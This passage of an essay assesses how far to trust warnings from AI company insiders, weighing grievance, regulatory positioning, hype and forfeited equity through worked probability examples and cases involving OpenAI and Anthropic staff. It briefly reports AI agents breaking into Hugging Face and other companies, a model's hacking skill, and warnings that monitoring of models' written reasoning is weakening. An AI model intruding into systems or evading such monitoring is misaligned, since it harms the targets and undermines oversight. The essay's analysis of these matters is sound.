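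The timing of the firings fits both retaliation and a leak investigation. Balesni had posted on 10 September that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans, so OpenAI may have acted against people who embarrassed it. But The Information had published its story on 1 September, so the company may equally have been looking for the source of a leak. Speaking out can't have been enough on its own to get someone fired, since 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition for pacing AI development that summer. A company could still enforce a vague rule more strictly against its critics, and comparing the three with colleagues who shared similar material but had not criticised OpenAI would help show whether OpenAI did.

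Their main technical warning is much easier to separate from the quarrel. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this text for signs of dangerous plans. Korbak and colleagues warn that this check is becoming less reliable. They began a position paper on the subject before they joined OpenAI, so losing their jobs can't have given them the idea. They also quote someone who wasn't dismissed, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the ability to monitor this reasoning is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

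Their claim that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak has less support. They made it after losing their jobs, they have reputations to defend, and they can no longer see what happens inside the company. An anonymous staff survey would be better evidence.

### When the warning causes the dismissal

Critics who allege grievance assume that the warning came after the company harmed the speaker. In several of these cases, the employee had raised a concern first. If companies dismiss people for raising concerns, many truthful insiders will look aggrieved by the time the public hears from them.

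In an invented example, 100 employees raise safety concerns inside their companies, and 60 are right and 40 are mistaken. The table shows the results of three policies for dismissing them.

| Who loses their job | Share of dismissed employees who were right | Share of remaining employees who were right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of those who are right and 30% of those who are mistaken | 18 of 30 (60%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
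| 40% of those who are right and 20% of those who are mistaken | 24 of 32 (75%) | 36 of 68 (53%) |
| 20% of those who are right and 40% of those who are mistaken | 12 of 28 (43%) | 48 of 72 (67%) |

If companies dismiss people simply for complaining, a dismissal is no evidence of whether the complaint was correct. If true complaints annoy managers more, perhaps because they are harder to answer, a dismissal makes the complaint more credible. It makes the complaint less credible if companies mostly dismiss people with poor judgement. Nobody has published figures that show which pattern AI companies follow, so a listener who discounts every dismissed insider is assuming that poor judgement is the usual reason for dismissal.

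### Memory and stale knowledge

A dispute can still distort an honest person's account. In a 1987 study by Cathy McFarland and Michael Ross, people rated their dating partners, then two months later rated them again and tried to recall their first ratings. Those who now thought less of their partner remembered their first ratings as harsher than they had been. A researcher who leaves a company on bad terms might similarly remember having been alarmed all along. She might also reinterpret old events, such as taking a manager's slow reply as evidence of a cover-up when at the time she had put it down to overwork.

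Dismissed employees also lose access to company information. Constantin reports that in late October 2026 OpenAI said its new monitoring systems had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead when the company replayed it. Someone who left at the start of that month may know well how the company monitored its agents in the summer, but not whether the new systems work. Aschenbrenner's account of OpenAI's security has the same limitation, since it is now more than two years old. Listeners should treat such claims as evidence about the period when the speaker worked there, and ask current staff or an outside auditor what has changed.

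### What dated records can show

The best answer to a charge of grievance is a record of the researcher's views from before the conflict. On 11 September 2026, before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Anyone who now suspects him of exaggerating can compare his later statements with that post.

A record made before the dismissal may not be early enough, because an employee who has just had a bad performance review might send a safety complaint to look like a whistleblower when the company fires him. The record should predate the first sign of trouble. This is a difficulty in Chatterjee's case, because he criticised the chip paper well before Google fired him but after the rejection that Goldie describes. An email to several colleagues is also better than a private note because it is harder to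 backdate.

The invented example gives an idea of how much a written record matters. Under the policy that dismisses 30 percent of both groups, 30 people lose their jobs after raising concerns, and 18 of them are right. Suppose that all 30 go public, and that six other dismissed employees, who never raised any concern, make one up out of spite. Half of the 36 public warnings are then true. If half of the 18 who were right and half of the 12 who were mistaken had put their concerns in writing, 9 of the 15 warnings with a record would be true, or 60 percent, compared with 9 of the 21 without one, or 43 percent. A missing record should therefore lower a listener's confidence only slightly, especially at companies where employees have reason to avoid leaving a paper trail.

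A record from before a dismissal shows that the belief was not invented afterward, though the belief may still be wrong. The record is stronger evidence when it describes a specific weakness that later causes trouble. According to a letter from twenty members of Congress that Constantin describes, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. The reports do not name the two employees, so the public can't tell whether either had a grudge, but the executives could have settled whether the warning was right by checking which tests had monitoring.

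## The charges of competitive positioning and hype

Even an open-minded insider who has no quarrel with anyone at work can profit from frightening people. The charge of competitive positioning is that a warning may bring rules that shut out the company's rivals, and the charge of hype is that it may advertise the company's product.

Critics often make both charges at once, but the two are hard to reconcile. Competitive positioning is profitable only if lawmakers believe the warning and write a rule that hurts competitors more than it hurts the company. Hype, however, is most profitable if lawmakers do nothing, because a ban or a long wait for approval would keep the product off the market.

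### Bootleggers and Baptists

The best-known form of the positioning charge comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), an essay by the economist Bruce Yandle, who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. Yandle had reviewed proposed regulations for the government in the 1970s, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that a few were afraid he would get rid of them.

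His example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. Dwight Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, adds that the bootleggers needed people with a moral argument, because financial interest alone might not have been enough to get a ban passed.

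Yandle's theory explains why a rule passes and who profits from it. It does not imply that alcohol is harmless, and it works best when the Baptists are sincere.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z invests in technology start-ups, applied the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He cast people who fear extinction as the Baptists and accepted that "they really mean it". His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and free, open-source software. He wrote that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". If so, readers can't judge whether AI is dangerous by whether a bootlegger is behind a proposed law.

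Andreessen also conceded that attacking people's motives wasn't enough. He argued separately that AI has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone because it is mathematics and code, and that those who predict otherwise offer no testable hypothesis. Readers can assess this argument without knowing who profits. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is relevant because OpenAI's agents did serious damage whether or not they "wanted" anything, though it is far from a test of whether AI could cause extinction.

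Andreessen questioned the Baptists' motives anyway, writing that AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". Volcanologists are also paid to study a danger, but their pay is not evidence that volcanoes are safe. The writer Alan Jacobs, in marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, objected that one of its supposed examples of paid attackers was a Stanford project that had looked for benefits as well as dangers and found many.

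The same suspicion applies to Andreessen. He said on a podcast that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", according to Fortune (2023). His firm, a16z, invests in those companies' smaller competitors, so it has an obvious interest in preventing such a cartel. The firm has since built its own political programme, which it describes as standing up for "builders and innovators".

### David Sacks and Anthropic

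In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested at a summit in Paris that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that a new frontier model later made officials reconsider. The article discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic.

In an October 2025 essay, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as 404 Media reported. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was harming start-ups.

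As an argument against Clark's warning, the accusation has three steps:

1. The rules Anthropic wants would hurt its rivals more than they would hurt Anthropic.
2. Anthropic warns about AI in order to get those rules.
3. So the warning is weak evidence of danger.

Outsiders can check the first step by reading the laws. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

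If complying cost every company a hypothetical $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.3 percent of its revenue, which was then running at $7 billion a year. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend 20 percent if the law covered it, which is the pattern Yandle described, but it is exempt and would spend nothing. A rival with $600 million in revenue would not be exempt and would spend 3.3 percent. The law therefore gives Anthropic little advantage over new companies, though it might give it some over mid-sized ones.

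The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly. If the law benefited large developers in general, we would expect the others to have backed it too. A critic could answer that Anthropic already published the kind of protocols the law requires, so it had less to change than the others did.

Amodei also argued that harming start-ups would make no sense, since tens of thousands of them are customers. This is true of start-ups that build products on Claude, but those that train their own models are competitors.

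Later events make the first step look even weaker. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models and asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Sacks, who had already left his post as AI czar, objected. If Anthropic was spreading fear to protect its market, the plan went badly wrong, though its failure doesn't rule out that motive.

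The dispute resumed that August on a podcast Sacks co-hosts, where he repeated the charge and another investor, Gavin Baker, criticised Amodei. Amodei replied to Baker in a post, writing that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones. Sacks then objected that any regulatory agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, accepts that large companies usually find it easier to comply with rules, but argues that such rules can still be worth having. Kahn notes that restaurant chains handle food safety law better than family restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the law.

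People on both sides have money at stake. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* notes that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic in Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025), belongs to a firm that invested in the company.

### Why a frightened company might not stop

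In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned, Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Hallas reports that Sacks presented the panic as a ploy that served the major companies. Sacks also asked why companies that claimed to be afraid needed the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) took this question as showing that the companies were bluffing. Andreessen had made the same point in 2023, when he advised readers to watch what AI developers do and ignore what they say.

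The question deserves an answer, because companies can slow down on their own. Kahn reports that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in mid-August.

A company may sincerely fear a race and still refuse to be the only one to slow down. Suppose that two companies each see a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both continue at full speed, 9 percent if only one slows down and 4 percent if both do. A company that slows down alone loses customers and reduces the danger by one percentage point, while a rule requiring both to slow down reduces it by six. A frightened company could reasonably refuse to slow down alone and lobby for the rule. A cynical one would do the same, so the behaviour does little to distinguish them.

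Companies reveal more about their motives when they choose between rules. A cynical company would likely prefer expensive paperwork that it can afford and its rivals can't, while a company that is frightened of the technology would likely accept limits on its own largest models, even if smaller rivals escape them.

### Donald Trump's "hoax"

On 14 September 2026 President Trump went much further than Sacks. He called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax and blamed efforts to limit the technology on a "SICK conspiracy" (AP, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers*, 2026). He also compared the fears to warnings about climate change (RTL Today, *Truth Social posts*, 2026) and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). On the same day, Strom's *The 'Anti-AI' Panic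 Is Led by...AI Companies* (2026) accused the companies of stoking panic to limit competition and win government bailouts.

A hoax is a falsehood that somebody spreads knowingly. Showing that a company profits from fear would not show that its warnings are false or that anyone there knows they are, since companies can also profit from true warnings, as makers of smoke alarms do. "Hoax" also fits badly with what Coxon's former colleagues wrote under their own names, which is good evidence that they believe in the danger.

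Trump's tone changed within weeks. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He may have learned something from his advisers or opinion polls, so neither his original remark nor the softer ones are good evidence about the danger.

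### Danger as advertising

The hype charge has a different history, and many of the people who make it distrust technology companies as much as Andreessen distrusts regulators.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts and then condemns what would follow if they were true. Belshaw gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Meta tells investors that its advertising is astonishingly good at making people buy things. Critics who accuse Meta of mind control angrily repeat the same claim, which pleases investors.

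Vinsel later complained, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that critics of technology study fashionable inventions that few people use yet and neglect the things that hurt people now. AI no longer fits that description because many people now use it.

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extend the criticism to AI. Bender wrote the *Stochastic Parrots* paper with Timnit Gebru, and Hanna, like Gebru, used to work on Google's Ethical AI team. Bender and Hanna argue that people who promise paradise and people who predict extinction both wrongly believe that companies are close to building a powerful artificial mind. In their view, both groups draw attention away from present harms such as biased decisions and badly paid work.

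The charge of criti-hype is that a critic has believed AI companies' advertising, which she can do without any financial stake in them. Proof that she is honest therefore doesn't answer the charge, but evidence about what the systems can do might. The events of 2026 support the people Bender and Hanna criticise on this point. AI agents solved a famous problem in mathematics and broke into real companies, so the claim that these systems are powerful no longer depends on advertising. Bender and Hanna could still be right that nobody has built anything like a mind, and that present harms get too little attention.

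The accusation that a company deliberately advertises through fear is about sincerity, and it depends on who is speaking and what they say.

### Who gains from which warning

The table sets out what four kinds of speaker could expect to gain from two common claims.

| Speaker | "AI will soon be dangerously powerful" | "My company, or my old one, is reckless" |
|---|---|---|
| Executive | Investors, customers and influence over new rules | Very little, and it invites lawsuits and inspections |
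| Employee with shares | A tiny part of any rise in the company's value | Probably a loss, if the shares fall or the company fires them |
| Former employee without shares | Attention, and perhaps work in advocacy | Attention, and perhaps revenge |
| Someone who has joined a rival or started a fund | A more valuable employer or fund | Customers and recruits for the rival, or a profit if the fund has bet against the company |

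Suspicion is most reasonable in the top row. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, asks for "a modicum of skepticism" about Amodei's motives because he has so much money in the AI race. That is fair, and the same skepticism would be just as fair toward an executive who called AI safe.

Less than two weeks after Jan Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat at OpenAI, he announced he was joining Anthropic. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers and researchers, so his remark helped his next employer. But someone who really thought OpenAI neglected safety would also have wanted to work for a company he considered more careful, so the move is consistent with either a sincere judgement or a self-serving one.

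Leopold Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund after OpenAI dismissed him and named it *Situational Awareness*, the title of his essay series forecasting very rapid AI progress. The fund gives him a reason to want others to believe the forecast, because investors who agree may push up the price of what he owns. It gives him much less reason to say that OpenAI's security was weak.

Coxon doesn't fit neatly into any row, since he left Anthropic before receiving shares but still had some in OpenAI. The Daily Wire described his message as a pitch for regulation at home and abroad. If the message were competitive positioning, it should benefit some company, yet he criticised both of his employers and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI. Such a ban could protect whichever company was leading when it began, but it would also stop that company from selling the better AI its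 investors were paying for.

### Recklessness before a share sale

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026) raised the possibility that Coxon's warning was publicity. The ideal frightening message for a company about to sell shares would be that its product is immensely powerful and in safe hands. Coxon said the product was immensely powerful but that the people building it were not acting responsibly, which gives regulators a reason to intervene and investors a reason to worry about who will pay for an accident.

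An insincere source who wanted to help Anthropic would often say that AI was powerful but seldom that Anthropic was reckless. By the likelihood formula, a listener who doubts Coxon's sincerity should therefore give more weight to the accusation of recklessness than to the claim that AI is powerful.

Defenders of the hype theory can reasonably reply that an accusation of recklessness may hurt one company and still raise valuations across the industry, because investors who hear that AI could take over the world may want to own part of it. Anthropic's share sale in November was the largest on record and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so the warning didn't ruin the sale, though it may not have helped either. Kahn cites reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $47 billion in May to $65 billion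 by August, which is a more ordinary reason to want the shares.

The charge of hype explains a warning's effect better than it explains an employee's motive for giving it. Suppose that a company is worth $1 trillion and that a frightening warning raises its value by 1 percent, or $10 billion. An employee with $2 million in shares gains $20,000. If she loses a job that pays $500,000 a year for speaking out, she gives up far more than she gains. The company's founders might profit greatly from the same warning, but a critic would need evidence that they arranged it.

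### Claude Mythos Preview as a test

Arguments about hype usually stall because outsiders can't examine the product, but in April 2026 Anthropic made a claim that they could test. It announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so much better at hacking than its predecessors that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

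Critics called the danger exaggerated, and Anthropic did stand to gain from the announcement, because calling a product too powerful to sell is unusually effective advertising. The restriction also cost the company sales, but that much publicity might be worth a short delay.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished between finding a flaw in software and exploiting it, which means using the flaw to carry out an attack. Epoch AI found a real jump in exploitation, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear whether the model had brought much practical gain in finding flaws.

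The review is evidence against the simplest version of the hype charge, because a company that had merely invented a danger would have had no jump in capability to show. But it doesn't fully support Anthropic. An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, so a model that is much better at only one of these tasks is less useful than one that is better at both. A lead of seven months over the trend also suggests that, if progress continued at its usual pace, other developers would soon have had similar models whatever Anthropic did with its own.

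Whether the model was dangerous enough to withhold is a separate judgement. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A sceptic could infer that there had been little to fear two months earlier. Anthropic's defenders could answer that organisations had used those months to repair their software while the company built the safeguards. Records of how many serious flaws the Glasswing partners repaired before June, and of how often the safeguards failed afterwards, would help to decide between these two views.

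### "Not a safe AI company"

Some critics who question Anthropic's motives also think that AI is dangerous. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns about catastrophic risk, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally.

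The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Sacks and the safety researchers who signed both point to a gap between Anthropic's warnings and its conduct. Sacks infers that the company exaggerates the danger, while the researchers think the danger is real and that Anthropic is adding to it. The gap can't show which of them is right about AI, because a company can exploit a danger whether or not it is real.

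Anthropic made commitments to pause and then withdrew them, which is better evidence about whether to trust its promises than about its motives. Readers can compare the two versions of its policy without guessing why it changed. The company might have dropped the commitments because it feared losing a race to less careful rivals, or because it had never meant to keep them. Either way, anyone who had relied on Anthropic to pause unilaterally now has less reason to.

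## Forfeited equity and careers as signals of sincerity

An employee who gives up shares or a well-paid job to criticise a company loses money immediately, and admirers of AI insiders often treat that loss as proof of sincerity. Economists call this a costly signal. It shows something about a person because people who lack the quality in question would find it too expensive to imitate. A company, by contrast, loses nothing on the day it promises to pause, which may be one reason Anthropic made such promises and later withdrew them.

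### How large the loss has to be

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains why employers might pay more for educated workers even if education taught them nothing. In an example with invented figures, a capable worker is worth $200,000 to an employer and a less capable one $100,000, but employers can't tell them apart. A year of study costs the capable worker $50,000 in fees and effort, and costs the less capable worker $100,000. If employers pay the higher wage only to people with eighteen months of study, the capable worker spends $75,000 to gain $100,000. The less capable worker would have to spend $150,000 for the same gain, so doesn't study. If employers asked for six months of study, both would study, and if they asked for three years, neither would.

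A financial loss can show that a warning is sincere only if it is larger than what an insincere speaker would gain from being believed, and no larger than what a sincere speaker would give up to be heard. Suppose that attention and consulting work would be worth $300,000 to an engineer who doesn't believe her own warning, while a colleague who thinks lives depend on it would give up as much as $2 million. Both would accept a loss of $100,000, so accepting it wouldn't show which of them was sincere. Only the sincere colleague would accept a loss of $1 million. A loss of $5 million would silence them both, and outsiders would be wrong to take their silence as a sign that all was well.

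### Cheap talk and burned money

Words alone are a much weaker signal of sincerity. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a speaker who knows the facts and a listener who must decide how to act on them. The speaker gives up nothing by talking, and wants a different response from the one the listener would choose with the same knowledge.

In a simple model, an insider knows how dangerous a system is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the listener starts out thinking every level equally likely. The listener wants a response that matches the danger, and the insider wants one 5 points stronger. A sensible listener doesn't take her figures at face value, because she would then add 5 to them. In the standard version of the model, she can convey at most whether the danger is low (up to about 13), medium (13 to 47) or high (above 47). The top band is the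 widest, so her most alarming message is also her vaguest. If she wanted a response 25 or more points stronger, nothing she said would carry any information.

In *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2000), David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks let the speaker in this model visibly destroy some of her own money. Burning a given sum costs every speaker the same amount, whereas Spence's capable workers found study easier than other people did. Burning money can still be informative, because a speaker who sees great danger gains more from a strong response than one who sees little. In the example, the insider can convey the exact level of danger by burning a sum proportional to it, so that a report of 60 costs her twice as much as a report of 30. This works even when she and the listener want such different things that words alone would be useless.

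OpenAI's old exit terms put the same shares at risk whether a former employee criticized the company mildly or predicted the end of the world. Accepting that risk is good evidence that someone wanted to be free to speak, but it does little to support any particular figure they later give, including Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts.

### What a sacrifice adds to a warning

In the invented example used earlier, a warning from an insider with even odds of being sincere raised the listener's estimate of the danger from 10 percent to 15.3. Suppose that the insider also accepts a heavy loss, which 10 percent of sincere warners would do but only 1 percent of insincere ones, whether or not the danger is real. Multiplying each term of the formula by the matching percentage gives

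**likelihood ratio = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.0425 / 0.0175 = 2.43**

The table compares this result with some alternatives.

| What the listener knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|
| The insider warned | 1.63 | 15.3% |
| She warned and accepted the loss | 2.43 | 21.3% |
| She warned and accepted a loss that 5% of insincere warners would also accept | 1.91 | 17.5% |
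| She warned but declined the loss | 1.59 | 15.0% |
| She warned and is certainly sincere | 2.67 | 22.9% |

The warning alone had lowered the listener's confidence in the insider's sincerity to 41 percent. The sacrifice raises that confidence to 87.5 percent, but it raises the listener's estimate of the danger by only six percentage points. No sacrifice can raise that estimate above 22.9 percent, the level that complete trust in her would justify.

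The result also depends heavily on how many insincere people would accept the loss, which nobody has measured for AI companies. Listeners can at best look at the circumstances of each case.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. The New York Times reported that he was prepared to forfeit all his vested shares, which he said were worth roughly $1.7 million. TIME put their value at about $2 million. On the web forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo guessed that the shares made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth.

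OpenAI gave departing employees little time to consider their exit papers. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a Vox report that two sets of papers Vox had seen expired after seven days. Most former employees gave in. When one refused and consulted a lawyer, the company stopped threatening to cancel his shares and instead told him that it could prevent him from selling them.

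Kokotajlo kept his shares in the end. After the press coverage, OpenAI promised not to take vested shares from anyone, including people who had refused to sign. So 80,000 Hours describes him as having risked the money.

Employees who hold shares in a private company can usually turn them into cash only when the company arranges a sale. According to CNBC reporting carried by Newsio (2024), OpenAI's former staff had typically had to wait months longer than current staff to sell. In June 2024 the company agreed to treat both groups alike, unless too many people wanted to sell, and to stop excluding those who had joined competitors. Newsio also reports that the company gave up enforcing terms that could force people to hand back shares at "fair market value". That December, about 400 current and former employees could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 each, Goldman (2024)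 reported.

None of this weakens Kokotajlo's refusal as a signal, because he had to decide before he knew whether he would lose the shares. The signal's strength depends on the loss he expected. If he thought there was an 80 percent chance that OpenAI would take the shares, his expected loss was $1.36 million; at 20 percent, it was $340,000. One commenter on LessWrong doubted that the threat would stand up in court, and anyone who shared that doubt would have expected to lose less. But Kokotajlo referred to "the equity I gave up" before OpenAI backed down, which suggests that he thought the money was gone.

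His loss was also tied to speech, because he could have left OpenAI, signed the agreement and kept everything. All he gained by giving up the shares was the freedom to criticise the company. He told the forum at the time that he wasn't sure what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". Someone seeking attention might pretend to be shy, but would be unlikely to risk most of his family's money before knowing what he wanted to say.

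Because OpenAI changed its policy, nobody there can send the same signal again. A former employee who criticises the company today may be just as sincere as Kokotajlo, but isn't risking vested shares under the old clause. On balance the public probably gains, since it now hears from people who could never have afforded to give up their shares.

### Jacob Coxon's unvested shares

Coxon lost shares he had not yet earned. He told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any would have vested and therefore had nothing to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". If the Daily Caller is right that he joined only in July, the six-month vesting cliff was closer to four months away.

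Axios gave no value for the shares, but TechSpot reports that stock pay at OpenAI averaged roughly $1.5 million per employee. If Coxon's grant were worth that much each year, the first six months would bring $750,000, so he might have collected about that much by working quietly for another two months and then posting the same thread. He could also expect the shares to become easier to sell, since Anthropic was preparing its public offering. Axios contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years at a company, presumably with their shares already vested.

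Coxon's loss was more certain than Kokotajlo's, because Anthropic didn't need to carry out a threat and public embarrassment was unlikely to make its chief executive give the shares back. But Coxon lost the shares by leaving, and he would have lost exactly as much if he had resigned without giving a warning. So would someone with the same shares who left because he disliked his manager. The forfeited shares are therefore good evidence that Coxon badly wanted to stop working at Anthropic, but a listener can connect them with his warning only by accepting his explanation of why he left.

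The amount an employee forfeits by leaving also depends on the vesting terms. OpenAI used to have a six-month cliff too, but Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reported that the company was dropping it so that new staff could take risks without fear of being dismissed before they received their first shares. Under the new rule, a researcher as frightened as Coxon who left OpenAI after four months could keep some shares, and her departure would look less heroic than Coxon's for reasons unrelated to her sincerity.

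Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, so a suspicious reader could say that he was damaging OpenAI's rival shortly before its share sale. However, he criticised OpenAI too, and the policies he supports would be bad for OpenAI's shareholders. On 9 November 2026, the political scientist Rob Reich questioned him before about 200 people at Stanford University. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports that Coxon called for a rule limiting training to 5 percent of AI computation. A company valued for the models it has yet to build would presumably be worth less under that rule.

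At the same event Coxon accused Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and David Sacks of saying only things "that benefit their stock price". His critics question his motives in the same way, and his accusation proves no more about AI than theirs do. He does fairly well by his own standard, though, since he was arguing against his financial interest as a shareholder.

Reich also asked Coxon what career advice he would give students. Coxon said that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over its own improvement. The answer was awkward because he had just left such a job on principle, and someone trying to make that sacrifice look as noble as possible would more likely have told students to stay away. He also called political activism "kind of cringe" while urging people to take it up. These remarks don't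 sound like a publicist's work, though many people who have publicists also make unplanned remarks.

### Subtracting the rewards

A forfeited sum overstates the sacrifice if the speaker expected something in return. Suppose an engineer gives up $800,000 in shares and sees a 5 percent chance of becoming famous, which would bring her $2 million from a book and speeches. Her expected reward is $100,000, which reduces her expected loss to $700,000. If sympathetic donors had promised beforehand to replace all her shares, she would expect to gain $100,000, and an insincere colleague would gladly accept the same deal.

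Fame should count only to the extent that the speaker could foresee it. Coxon's resignation thread reached a far larger audience than the comparable posts by Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma. He had given the Wall Street Journal an exclusive, so he evidently hoped for attention, but he could hardly have expected that much. Kokotajlo also became much better known. TIME profiled him, and 80,000 Hours reports that about a million people visited the website of his group's *AI 2027* scenario within weeks. That success came a year after he refused to sign and depended to an unusual degree on work he hadn't yet done when he refused.

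In the LessWrong discussion, simeon_c proposed that funders of AI safety work reimburse part of what Kokotajlo had lost, to reward him and encourage others. Kokotajlo had already refused to sign, so the proposal can't have reduced the loss he expected unless he had guessed that someone would offer. But if such payments became routine, each later sacrifice would be weaker evidence of the employee's sincerity. Donors might reasonably pay anyway, because an honest employee with children and a mortgage may have as much to report as a rich one, and the public needs that information more than proof of her courage.

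A new job can also make up for much of the loss. Leike, for instance, left a well-paid position at OpenAI for another at Anthropic. Kokotajlo went on to run a non-profit, where the pay is usually lower, but his refusal to sign may have helped him there, because in some circles refusing was close to a job qualification. Another commenter in the same discussion argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI developer should probably not lead an AI safety organisation.

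Funding for AI safety jobs is not fully independent of the AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the safety group Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that a possible $40 billion a year in further giving depends on two stock market listings. A researcher who leaves an AI company in the hope of joining a safety group may therefore still benefit if AI shares rise. If money were her motive, she would have reason to alarm donors but not investors.

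Forfeiting the same sum is a larger sacrifice for someone with less wealth. A founder with $50 million who forfeited $1.7 million would lose 3.4 percent of her fortune, compared with 85 percent for Kokotajlo. Even his percentage may overstate how large the sacrifice felt, since a young researcher with rare skills can expect to earn a good salary again. He told people who worried about his family, "We are doing fine". An older employee with fewer job prospects might find a much smaller loss harder to bear.

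A loss must also be foreseeable to count as a signal. If a company dismisses a researcher without warning and her unvested shares disappear, she did not choose the loss. Tomek Korbak and his colleagues, whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, may have known they were taking a risk by speaking openly, but losing their jobs shows their sincerity only to the extent that they foresaw it and carried on. Listeners must also be able to confirm the loss. The figures for Kokotajlo's shares come from him, although the exit papers that Vox published independently show that the threat was real.

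### What keeping shares shows

Critics sometimes reverse the argument and ask why employees who say AI could kill everyone still work for an AI company and hold its shares. In the table, the listener's estimate is 15.0 percent for an insider who warns but declines the loss, barely below the 15.3 percent when the listener knows only that the insider has warned. Most sincere people wouldn't make a huge sacrifice, so failing to make one is very weak evidence of insincerity. Jacob Hilton, for example, signed OpenAI's agreement to save his shares and later signed *A Right to Warn*.

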